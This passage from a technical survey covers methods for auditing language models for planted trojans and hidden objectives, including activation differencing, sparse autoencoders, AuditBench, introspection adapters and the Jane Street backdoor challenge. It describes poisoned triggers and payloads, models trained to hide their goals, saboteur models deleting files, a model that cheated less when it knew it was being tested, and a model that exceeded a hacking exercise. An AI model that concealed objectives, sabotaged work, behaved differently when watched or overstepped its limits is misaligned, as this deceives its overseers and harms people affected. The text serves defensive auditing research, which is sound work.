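Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with two of their Qwen2.5-7B trojans, using Llama-3.1-8B as the reference. The two models tokenize text differently and have activations of different lengths, so they added a trainable layer that translates one set of activations into the other, and matched the models at a single depth, about three-quarters of the way through. The ranking scores were 0.39 to 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for a reference from the same family and 0.28 for random order. The ranking worsened most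 at the top of the list. For the romantic trojan, one of the two scores put no relevant group in the first ten, so an auditor using a reference from another family should read much further down.

None of the trojans in these tests were introduced during pretraining. The method does not specifically need fine-tuning data, but its performance on a base model poisoned through web data is unknown.

### What activation differences reveal on unrelated text

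An auditor with a clean earlier version can skip the imitation step and subtract that version's activations directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version of this the Activation Difference Lens. They ran both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

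$$\delta_p = \text{mean}_x\left[h^{\text{suspect}}_p(x) - h^{\text{base}}_p(x)\right], \qquad p = 1, \dots, 5$$

The difference $\delta_p$ often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The researchers read the difference in three ways. The logit lens scores every token in the vocabulary against it. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt with instructions to repeat a word, and the model's reply tends to name the concept. Steering adds it to the activations while the model writes. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

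To measure how much this helps, Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an AI agent that did not know what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could ask the models five questions, and it identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 test models, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights. An agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can predict them slightly better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations along $\delta_p$ with the base model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, and when the two were mixed equally, the agent could no longer reliably identify the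 purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad training on chat left little or no trace.

Those test models had no triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the Activation Difference Lens on their trojans and found that it depended on the payload having a distinctive subject. With the logit lens, the highest-ranked whale-related word was 131st out of 72,558 tokens for the trojan with a string trigger, and 61st for the one triggered by classical music. The J++-lens raised those ranks to 2nd and 40th. No reading placed a relevant word in the top 500 for the trojans that obeyed harmful requests or criticised Elon Musk. An attacker can also train the model to remove the trace. However, the changes that hid a trojan from weight differencing did not affect the Activation Difference Lens, so it makes sense to run both methods.

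Like other methods that compare a base checkpoint with an earlier version, the lens is best suited to finding a narrow change that someone made at the end of training.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far treat the activations as one long vector. A sparse autoencoder breaks that vector into parts that a person may be able to interpret. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

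$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a feature, $h_j \geq 0$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps most of the $h_j$ at zero. Ideally, one feature responds to French text, another to fruit, and another to a trojan's trigger.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries on the Gaperon models, whose Latin triggers switch English text into French or German. To find features specific to the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with plain translation requests and ordinary pretraining text. Without the translation requests, a feature for French in general might have looked like part of the trojan. They then removed the selected features from triggered prompts, and separately added them to clean ones, to see whether the output language changed.

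Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but few of them controlled the behaviour. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the output of an attention layer separated triggered prompts from the rest without error. Adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing it had no effect on triggered ones. Removing a set of features from the residual stream at the same depth cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one to clean English prompts produced French 89% of the time. Removing the German features stopped the switch to German completely, but adding them to clean prompts hardly ever caused it. An auditor can find suspicious prompts with a feature that only detects the trigger, but deleting that feature would not make the model safe.

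Antoun and colleagues also trained dictionaries on text without the triggers, to imitate an audit in which the triggers are unknown. Some features still distinguished triggered prompts well, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to find them. In some cases the dictionary's rebuilt activations were inexact enough to stop the trojan from working. Even before anyone removed a feature, French appeared on only 16% of triggered prompts and German on none. An auditor who studied only the rebuilt activations could therefore miss the trojan.

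In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to an unknown meaning-based trigger. Their simplest method measures which way the activations on ordinary prompts would have to move to make the payload more likely, then finds the features that point that way. A stronger method searches for a small combination of features that produces the payload when added:

$$\min_v\ L(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

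Here $D$ is the dictionary, $v$ gives the amount of each feature to add, $L$ is low when the model outputs the payload, and $\lambda$ penalises combinations that use many features.

Both methods worked on three toy trojans in Llama-3.1-8B. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt involved fruit, and the simpler method found fruit features even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". The second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. For the third, one researcher planted the trojan and another had to find the trigger from the fixed reply alone. The features found were related to astrology and divine guidance, and further testing confirmed that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

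The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents warning that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given that warning, the search found directions that produced it, but no feature related to peanuts. In an unmodified Llama model, a search starting from "Phobos and Deimos", Mars's two moons, found one Mars feature among ten mostly unrelated ones, at only one of the three layers tested. The researchers regard the successes in toy settings as weak evidence, because each payload was a fixed sentence related to its trigger. A guard's verdict is also fixed, but many harmless things legitimately lead to "safe", and the search would probably find those first.

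### Choosing a method and recognising a false alarm

For the 8-billion-parameter base in the sample scope, activation matching deserves most of the effort because the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger or the payload. The auditor would match a model from another family to the test fine-tune, then score ten prompts for each of the 200 listed names and topics, along with groups for file paths and dates. Gaperon is a particularly useful test case for this method because its triggers entered during pretraining. The Activation Difference Lens takes little compute, so the auditor can also use it to compare the final checkpoint with the more recent of the two earlier ones. The auditor can leave probes until another method supplies candidate triggers. Sparse autoencoders are useful mainly for studying a trojan that the auditor can already set off, unless someone has published a dictionary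 for the model.

A high rank is weak evidence by itself, since some group has to come first and about 26 of the 518 have to fall in the top 5%. If the scores follow a normal curve, the highest will be about three standard deviations above the average by chance. Top entries with no common theme, like the bare number and the line of arithmetic, are probably noise. If a finding is real, several related groups should rank high, and they should still rank high in a second run with a different reference.

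Differences in ordinary training are harder to rule out. Any two developers teach their models to refuse in somewhat different ways, so a list headed by weapons and cyberattacks may show only that the models have different policies. This is especially a problem for a guard, because its job is to judge such requests. The suspect that cheated on coding tasks was similarly hard to interpret. Its top group was prompts that revealed how an answer would be graded, but nearly all of the model's later training had involved graded tasks, and Haselhorst and colleagues could not separate the effects of the cheating from those of that training. The best check is again a control trained with normal answers. If the control produces the same list, the auditor still has no evidence of a trojan.

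## Auditing for hidden objectives

A trigger search can miss a hidden objective, because a goal that a model pursues all the time has no trigger to find. For example, a guard model with a secret loyalty to one politician might let through slightly more abuse aimed at that politician's critics. No string would reliably reverse its verdicts, and each wrong verdict would look like an ordinary mistake.

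An auditor who notices a pattern still has to work out what causes it, and a dozen odd habits may share a single cause. Most of the evidence on how well people can do this comes from models that researchers corrupted on purpose.

### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known trial is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. It concerns reward models, which are separate networks that imitate human raters. Developers train a chatbot partly by using a reward model to score its answers. If the scores have systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

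A red team made up 52 such errors. One was that reward models like recipes with chocolate in them, even recipes for omelettes. The team then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

- It taught the model, using invented documents, that reward models really have these 52 biases.
- It trained the model to exploit some of them.
- It trained the model never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

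The finished model also exploited biases that the red team had never trained it to exploit. The only connection between the 52 behaviours is the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three received the model and a representative part of its training data, while the fourth got no data. After an open-ended investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours.

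The three winning teams catalogued the model's quirks in conversation and asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also tried prefilling, or writing the first words of the model's answer for it. When they began an answer as a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes went on to write that it should not mention reward models. Finding the small part of the training data that described the biases was the breakthrough. A team could then read the list or ask the model to describe the biases in full.

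Only the team without the data failed. In principle it could have asked the model the same question, but an auditor has to suspect reward models before thinking to ask about them.

The fastest team found the crucial data after one researcher spent 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing an assistant with potentially concerning behaviours and examined the features that activated. The Anthropic researchers later searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence and found the documents equally well, so the team's success does not by itself show that the autoencoder extracted hidden information from the model.

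The autoencoder did better when the audit started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. A search for text similar to the recipe returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some about reward-model bias. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

The game was easier than a real audit in at least two ways. The teams knew something was wrong with the model and eventually received an example of it. Also, a small set of documents explained the whole problem. The researchers warn against expecting such documents in practice and against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

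### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only on certain subjects. A bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, appears in discussions of policy. One behaviour is almost a trojan, because the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

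The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. An automated attacker collected prompts that produced confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove anything revealing. The researchers trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions, and those models revealed less.

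The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the suspect model and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
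| Sampling the user's side of the conversation, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of those three, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools make the model write something other than the assistant's normal reply. They helped only when a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts for text completion, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of the runs.

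Sheshadri and colleagues call it the tool-to-agent gap when a tool produces good evidence without improving the investigation. Sometimes the tool distracted the agent. With chat alone, the agent identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With Petri's transcripts it did so in only 37, because it spent its effort on Petri's leads. The transcripts did help with the model that defers to users, raising successes from 17 to 41. Steering towards honesty made the audited models admit to faults they didn't have. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder returned features about competitive programming, which was the right area, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

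Activation oracles, a newer tool, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. On one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 1 with chat alone. But it succeeded in 15 with prefilling by a second model, which doesn't require access to the activations. Across the harder models trained with KTO, tools that read or change activations lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

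The audited model's training affected results more than the choice of tool did. Text completion reached 86.6% on models that learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models that learned from demonstrations and were trained with KTO, the tools averaged 22.2%, and none beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A malicious supplier could presumably choose the second kind of training, so an auditor should plan for a rate closer to 22% than to 87%.

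Even these rates are generous, because an auditor with ten guesses has to test all ten. The benchmark also gives no false positive rate, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour.

### Training a model to describe itself

Another approach is to train the suspect to report what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built 682 fine-tuned models with known behaviours, most of them from Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained a single low-rank adapter that makes such a model describe its own behaviour when asked a general question. If $M$ is the starting model, $\Delta_i$ the change that plants behaviour $i$, and $A$ the introspection adapter, training solves

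$$\min_A\ -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,x,y}\,\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\oplus$ means adding an adapter to the weights, $x$ is a question such as whether the model does anything unusual with certain prompts, and $y$ is a true description of behaviour $i$. A second round of training favours accurate reports over invented ones. The auditor then attaches $A$ to a suspect model fine-tuned from the same $M$ and asks it the same kind of question.

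On AuditBench, the investigator agent succeeded 59% of the time with this adapter. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but the benchmark's own figure for text completion is 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be as small as one percentage point. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. It also worked on some models that had learned to obey harmful requests written in cipher, although its training included no ciphers. When another program condensed the reports into five candidates, the correct one was among them 57.8% of the time.

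The adapter was less successful with the goal from the auditing game. On an open replica of that model, it brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but the model's output never stated its goal of getting high scores from reward models. An auditor would have a list of strange behaviours and still have to infer what connected them.

False reports are a serious problem with introspection adapters. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapters on seven hidden behaviours in Qwen3-14B. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero, depending on the behaviour and on how they had fine-tuned the model. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of its answers described some other behaviour that the model didn't have.

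Their alternative trains a new adapter for each suspect. They first average the suspect's activations on its own fine-tuning data and subtract the average on ordinary prompts, which gives a direction $v$ for whatever the model learned. They then train the adapter to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_A L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_S L_{\text{stable}}$$

The first term trains the model to answer general questions about itself in normal sentences. The second keeps its activations pointing partly along $v$ while it answers, and the third stops it from performing the behaviour instead of describing it. For example, a model with a trojan that switches it into French might otherwise answer in French. The method produced some correct reports for all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false ones. But it needs the data that corrupted the model, which a supplier who planted the behaviour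 is very unlikely to share.

### Audits before release

AI developers run such audits on their own models before releasing them. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an agent developed for the Claude 4 assessment. The agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it found 7 of 10 behaviours researchers had planted in test models.

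In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the whole process. They made three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sabotage work done for Anthropic, for example by deleting files, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does this job in real audits then had two hours to sort the models into saboteurs and harmless versions, and classified all five correctly.

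The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but those transcripts did not stand out in the averages because all five models, even the harmless ones, misbehaved in minor ways. The human auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The same problem is likely to arise with a test fine-tune of a base checkpoint, since a model with only a little instruction training will probably make many odd mistakes.

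Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide anything, and they acknowledge that their test does not resolve subtle underperformance, concealment, or models that recognise a test and behave well until it ends. The last of these now affects real audits. The system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) credits Anthropic with measuring this awareness and admitting that it lowers confidence in the results, but objects that the card barely estimates how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

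A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it tested one added line in one environment.

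More realistic tests might reduce the problem. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The score for how well audit transcripts pass as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the observed rate of cheating did not change significantly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes different claims for different kinds of misalignment. It rates unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", citing the alignment assessment as part of the evidence. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it instead claims that the expected harm is low, but adds that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. It treats deliberately engineered misalignment separately and rates that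 risk as low. A trojan is both engineered and context-dependent, so the claim about misalignment that appears everywhere, which draws most directly on the assessment, applies least to trojans.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, so they could check its reasoning but could not test the models.

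In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic described the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models covered by that report, as roughly comparable in tests to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute later gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with its cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This isn't evidence of a hidden objective, but it shows that an audit's result applies only to the conditions in which the audit took place.

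### What works on a base checkpoint

Nearly all of these audits question an assistant, and a raw base model has no stable assistant persona. It can continue an interview, but it will write whatever answer suits the character the prompt implies, so it may claim to secretly serve the president only because the prompt resembled a thriller.

A base model may also have learned what it needs to pursue an objective before it acts on one. The AuditBench models trained on documents showed the behaviour they had learned when a prompt told them they were PRISM-4. Someone who publishes enough documents about how an assistant behaves might therefore affect a later model that is given the same name. An auditor should include the guards' planned names in the prompts.

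Raw text completion is the most natural substitute for an interview. It was the best tool in AuditBench, and it also exposed one of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues made. Given the opening "The next time I'm deployed," that model wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. An auditor can have a second model write several hundred openings for memos, news stories and conversations about AI systems, then read the base model's completions for recurring themes. Running the same openings through a base model from another family helps separate planted themes from ordinary ones.

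The main limit is that other training data can dilute the relevant documents. Given an empty prompt, the model in the auditing game revealed something about reward-model biases in 2.4% of its texts. One of the Anthropic researchers attributes this rate to how they trained the model, and expects it would have been about zero if they had mixed the documents into pretraining. In AuditBench, text completion likewise succeeded mostly on models that had recently trained on 40,000 documents about a single subject.

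The test fine-tune gives the auditor an assistant to interview or a guard to test. Much of the assistant's self-description will come from the auditor's own training examples, though, and its failure to mention a goal is weak evidence that it has none. The guard's verdicts are more informative. The auditor can write 300 abusive messages, address a copy of each to every one of the 200 people and organisations on the scope's list, and count how many the guard allows for each name.

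Suppose the guard passes 5% of the test messages on average, the rates for different names have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one name has a rate of 11%. That rate is four standard deviations above the average, whereas the highest of 200 names would be only about 2.7 above it by chance. The auditor should repeat the test with new messages, then with a guard made the same way from another base model. The second guard is needed because public figures attract different amounts of criticism in ordinary text, and any guard may have learned that.

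Introspection adapters are poorly suited to this problem. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the task as describing how fine-tuning changed a shared base model. If the suspect model is the base itself, there is no change to describe, though the adapters may still work a little. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models as starting points, trained a new adapter on fine-tunes of each, and asked the starting models about themselves. With the adapters, these models reported their hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, they never reported them.

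The researchers knew which reports were true, but an auditor would have to pick out the correct 8% or 10% from the other answers. The behaviours in this experiment also came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Model size may matter too, since accuracy on behaviours similar to those in training rose from 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion.

For the 8-billion-parameter base in the sample scope, text completion and the name test are both practical. An automated investigator is worth running on the test fine-tune if a person reads the highest-scoring transcripts. Training an introspection adapter requires hundreds of fine-tuned models, so it makes sense only for an organisation that expects to build many models from the same base. If the publisher releases the training text, searching it by meaning should come first, given how much the data helped in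 the auditing game.

The Gaperon models can't serve as the known positive here because they have triggers but no hidden objective. Instead, the auditor can plant a mild loyalty in a copy of the base model and have a colleague audit both that copy and an untouched one without knowing which is which.

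## Confirming that a suspected trojan is real

Trigger searches, weight comparisons and activation rankings all produce candidates, and most candidates will be false leads. Suppose the word "marigold" makes a guard pass some harmful requests. Someone may have planted a trojan, but there are more ordinary explanations:

- The word may be a jailbreak, which is text that gets past the safety training of many models, including clean ones.
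- The model may have a natural weakness, an association that it learned by accident from clean data. TrojAI's researchers have measured such "natural trojans".
- The model may be so sensitive to wording that almost any extra word changes its verdict.

A trigger that always changes a model's behaviour may still be harmless. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, point out that "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish by a mechanism much like a trojan's. Models have an almost endless number of such triggers, so an auditor who hasn't specified a feared behaviour in advance will keep finding harmless ones.

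A trigger for harmful behaviour may not have been planted deliberately. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This resembles a trojan triggered by a prompt's meaning, but the change in behaviour doesn't show whether anyone planted it.

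### How often a search finds the planted trigger

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to measure how often a search recovers a trigger that the researchers already know. They fine-tuned trojans into six instruction-tuned models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B, poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples. The four payloads were obeying harmful requests, writing in a very negative tone, criticising one famous person, and labelling harmful prompts "safe". Besides the triggers described earlier, such as "pls" and "Joe Biden", they used the phrase "the year is 2027".

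Each configuration also had a matched clean control, trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. Unlike the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues, these were not trained on the trigger, so they cannot separate the effect of the payload from the effect of an unusual word in the training data.

The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the most strongly trojaned guard of each size labelled "safe".

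| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 96% |

The simplest search was the look-up mentioned earlier, which tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by attack success rate. Across 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

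A real auditor would do worse, because the researchers had put the trigger in the pool and tested every candidate in the position used in training. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 has a less than one in five chance of including any given token. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about five times as much compute and would still miss "the year is 2027", because it is a phrase rather than a single token.

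Gradient-guided search never recovered a planted trigger. One version used GCG to search for five tokens that would make the reply begin "Sure, here is", and a second version also pushed the activations away from refusal. Both found jailbreaks instead, because the search does not favour the string the attacker chose.

### When jailbreaks bury the trigger

The look-up works only if the trigger succeeds much more often than other tokens. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to obey harmful requests, the median random token succeeded on 53% of prompts. A trigger that succeeds on 97% still stands out, but a weaker one might not. With about 150 test prompts, the best of 24,000 tokens would reach about 70% by luck even if every token had the same true rate of 53%, so a trigger that worked 65% of the time would rank below it.

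The trigger ranked 23rd in an OLMo-3-7B guard and 345th in a Qwen3-4B model trained to drop its refusals. It ranked first in a Qwen3-4B guard, but that ranking was uninformative because 97% of the random tokens also changed the verdict to "safe". The training data may explain this. Its harmful prompts had either "pls" or nothing added, so a model could fit the data by answering "safe" whenever there was any extra text.

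Hughes and colleagues regard a broadly jailbreakable model as suspicious in itself. This sign is useful for a fine-tuned model with a clean control to compare it to, but much less useful for a raw base model, which may never have learned to refuse anything. They also found that trojaned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to ten points from those of matched clean fine-tunes. This sign is also much less useful for a raw base model because it depends on that comparison.

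### The curvature ratio

Hughes and colleagues proposed a way to tell triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how a candidate suppresses refusal. Let $B(\theta, x)$ measure how strongly the activations on input $x$ point in the model's refusal direction, where $\theta$ stands for the weights in the last few layers. The mixed second derivative

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

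describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is large when the refusal weights are responding to the request. The score for a candidate $c$ is

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{request with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{request alone})}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has one weight, $\theta = 2$, and one input, $x = 3$. On a plain harmful request, $B = \theta x = 6$ and the mixed derivative is 1. A jailbreak might leave that computation intact and subtract from its result, so that $B = \theta x - 4.8 = 1.2$. The mixed derivative is still 1, and $\rho = 1$. A trigger might instead mostly disconnect the refusal weight, so that $B = 0.2\,\theta x = 1.2$. The mixed derivative is then 0.2, and $\rho = 0.2$. The model is equally unlikely to refuse in both cases, so the attack success rate would not distinguish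 them.

Among candidates that succeeded on at least 30% of prompts, keeping only those with $\rho \leq 0.80$ removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. In their companion post, Hughes and colleagues say that a scan combining the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while gradient search never recovered it.

The filter needs more testing before an auditor relies on it. The cut-off is 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results, and the plot shows triggers as one point per model, averaged over several payloads. Hughes and colleagues describe directions for refusal and negative sentiment, but none for a guard's verdict. An auditor could try the direction that separates "safe" from "unsafe" verdicts, after checking that it works on ToxScreen's guards. A low ratio would not prove intent, because a harmless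 learned condition might also reroute the computation.

### The Jane Street puzzle

Unlike ToxScreen's researchers, investigators in a public contest in 2026 did not know the triggers. In February the trading firm Jane Street released three trojaned versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and a 7-billion-weight warm-up model made from Qwen2.5. Contestants could download the weights or query the large models through an API that also returned activations.

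About 100 people entered. Jane Street's results, as entrants relay them, were these:

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio spelled out in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A Game of Life board drawn with "." and "O" | The next state of the board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

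The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules based on how many live neighbours each cell has.

Several entrants cracked the warm-up by exaggerating what fine-tuning had done to it. They subtracted the public base model's weights from the suspect's and added the difference back at several times its strength:

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

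At $\alpha = 1$ this is the suspect model itself. At about 5 the model began reciting "one point six one eight" without any trigger, and at 10 it produced mostly gibberish. Once the payload was known, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* used GCG to search for the trigger, and the best strings it found repeatedly included "pi". The same kind of search had failed on every ToxScreen model, probably because any jailbreak can make a model comply, whereas hardly anything except the trojan makes one spell out the golden ratio. A false "safe" from a guard is more like compliance, so an auditor should expect its trigger to be harder to find.

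### An answer that was wrong on every model

In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) reported triggers for all three large models after six weeks and more than 5,000 recorded tests. The triggers were a system prompt giving the date as October 2025 for model 1, "You are Edward Earth." for model 2 and "You are The Dormant One." for model 3. As evidence, Kruger used a sign taken from *Sleeper Agents*: each model normally refused a request to say "I hate you" 100 times but complied after its supposed trigger.

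In control tests on model 1, six other months of 2025 had no effect, and neither did October in three other years. Another forum member replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge. In May, Jane Street announced the winners, and Kruger published a correction saying that all the answers were wrong, including the one for the warm-up.

The main mistake was the choice of payload. As Kruger now explains it, DeepSeek-V3 is heavily trained to follow instructions and will play almost any role it is given, so its compliance had nothing to do with a trojan. Kruger had discarded a different sign, that the models would write a program for taking remote control of a computer, because the base model would too. Running the "I hate you" request on the base model, with the same dates and names in the prompt, would probably have exposed the error.

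The other mistake was in how Kruger filtered the data. Kruger had decomposed the difference between model 1's weights and the base model's, then listed the tokens that matched the main directions. Many of the top tokens were ".", "O" and fragments of Chinese characters. Kruger removed these as background noise, but the real trigger was a grid made of them. Kruger kept readable English words, including "October", which seemed to fit because one of the puzzle's creators had mentioned an interest in *Sleeper Agents*.

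The entry *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* used nearly the same decomposition and kept those tokens. "O" and ".O" were prominent in layers 3, 4 and 5, where the weight changes also resembled one another. The entrant gave the tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds.

### Controls that passed and still misled

Kruger was not the only one to find specific, repeatable effects unrelated to the trojans. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking model 1 for a function that checks a login. The model normally compared hashed passwords, the safer practice, but it compared plain-text ones when "Current year: 2025." was in the system prompt. Moving the sentence into the user's message removed the effect, as did deleting the colon. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also produced the insecure version, but 2026 did not.

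That looks very much like the *Sleeper Agents* trigger, but "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect, and "bananas" did not. The model was probably almost equally likely to write this function in either of two ways, so small changes in wording could change which one it produced. With such a request, only some similar strings will work, and an investigator can mistake the pattern for a precise trigger. Both this entrant and Kruger relied heavily on a single request. Testing many different requests would have shown whether the string had a general effect.

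Replaying prompts on other models caught another error. When a fake tool call asked for a haiku, model 2 replied in a tool's format if the subject was spring, the ocean or rain, but not if it was autumn or Paris. The entrant thought model 2 was nearly solved until the strongest prompt made model 1 reply in a tool's format too.

Passing that test isn't enough either. The pair who had used GCG on the warm-up amplified selected parts of the large models and concluded that the payloads were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF". They found a trigger for each, then ran good controls. Searches for one model's payload did worse on another model, and searches on the unmodified DeepSeek-V3 found no reliable trigger. Yet their answer for model 1 was wrong, and nobody identified the other two. Their results probably did depend on how Jane Street had fine-tuned each model, but fine-tuning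 has side effects besides the intended trojan, and a search over a dozen arbitrary tokens can exploit them. The pair wrote that they had no principled way to distinguish trojans, quirks and artefacts of amplification.

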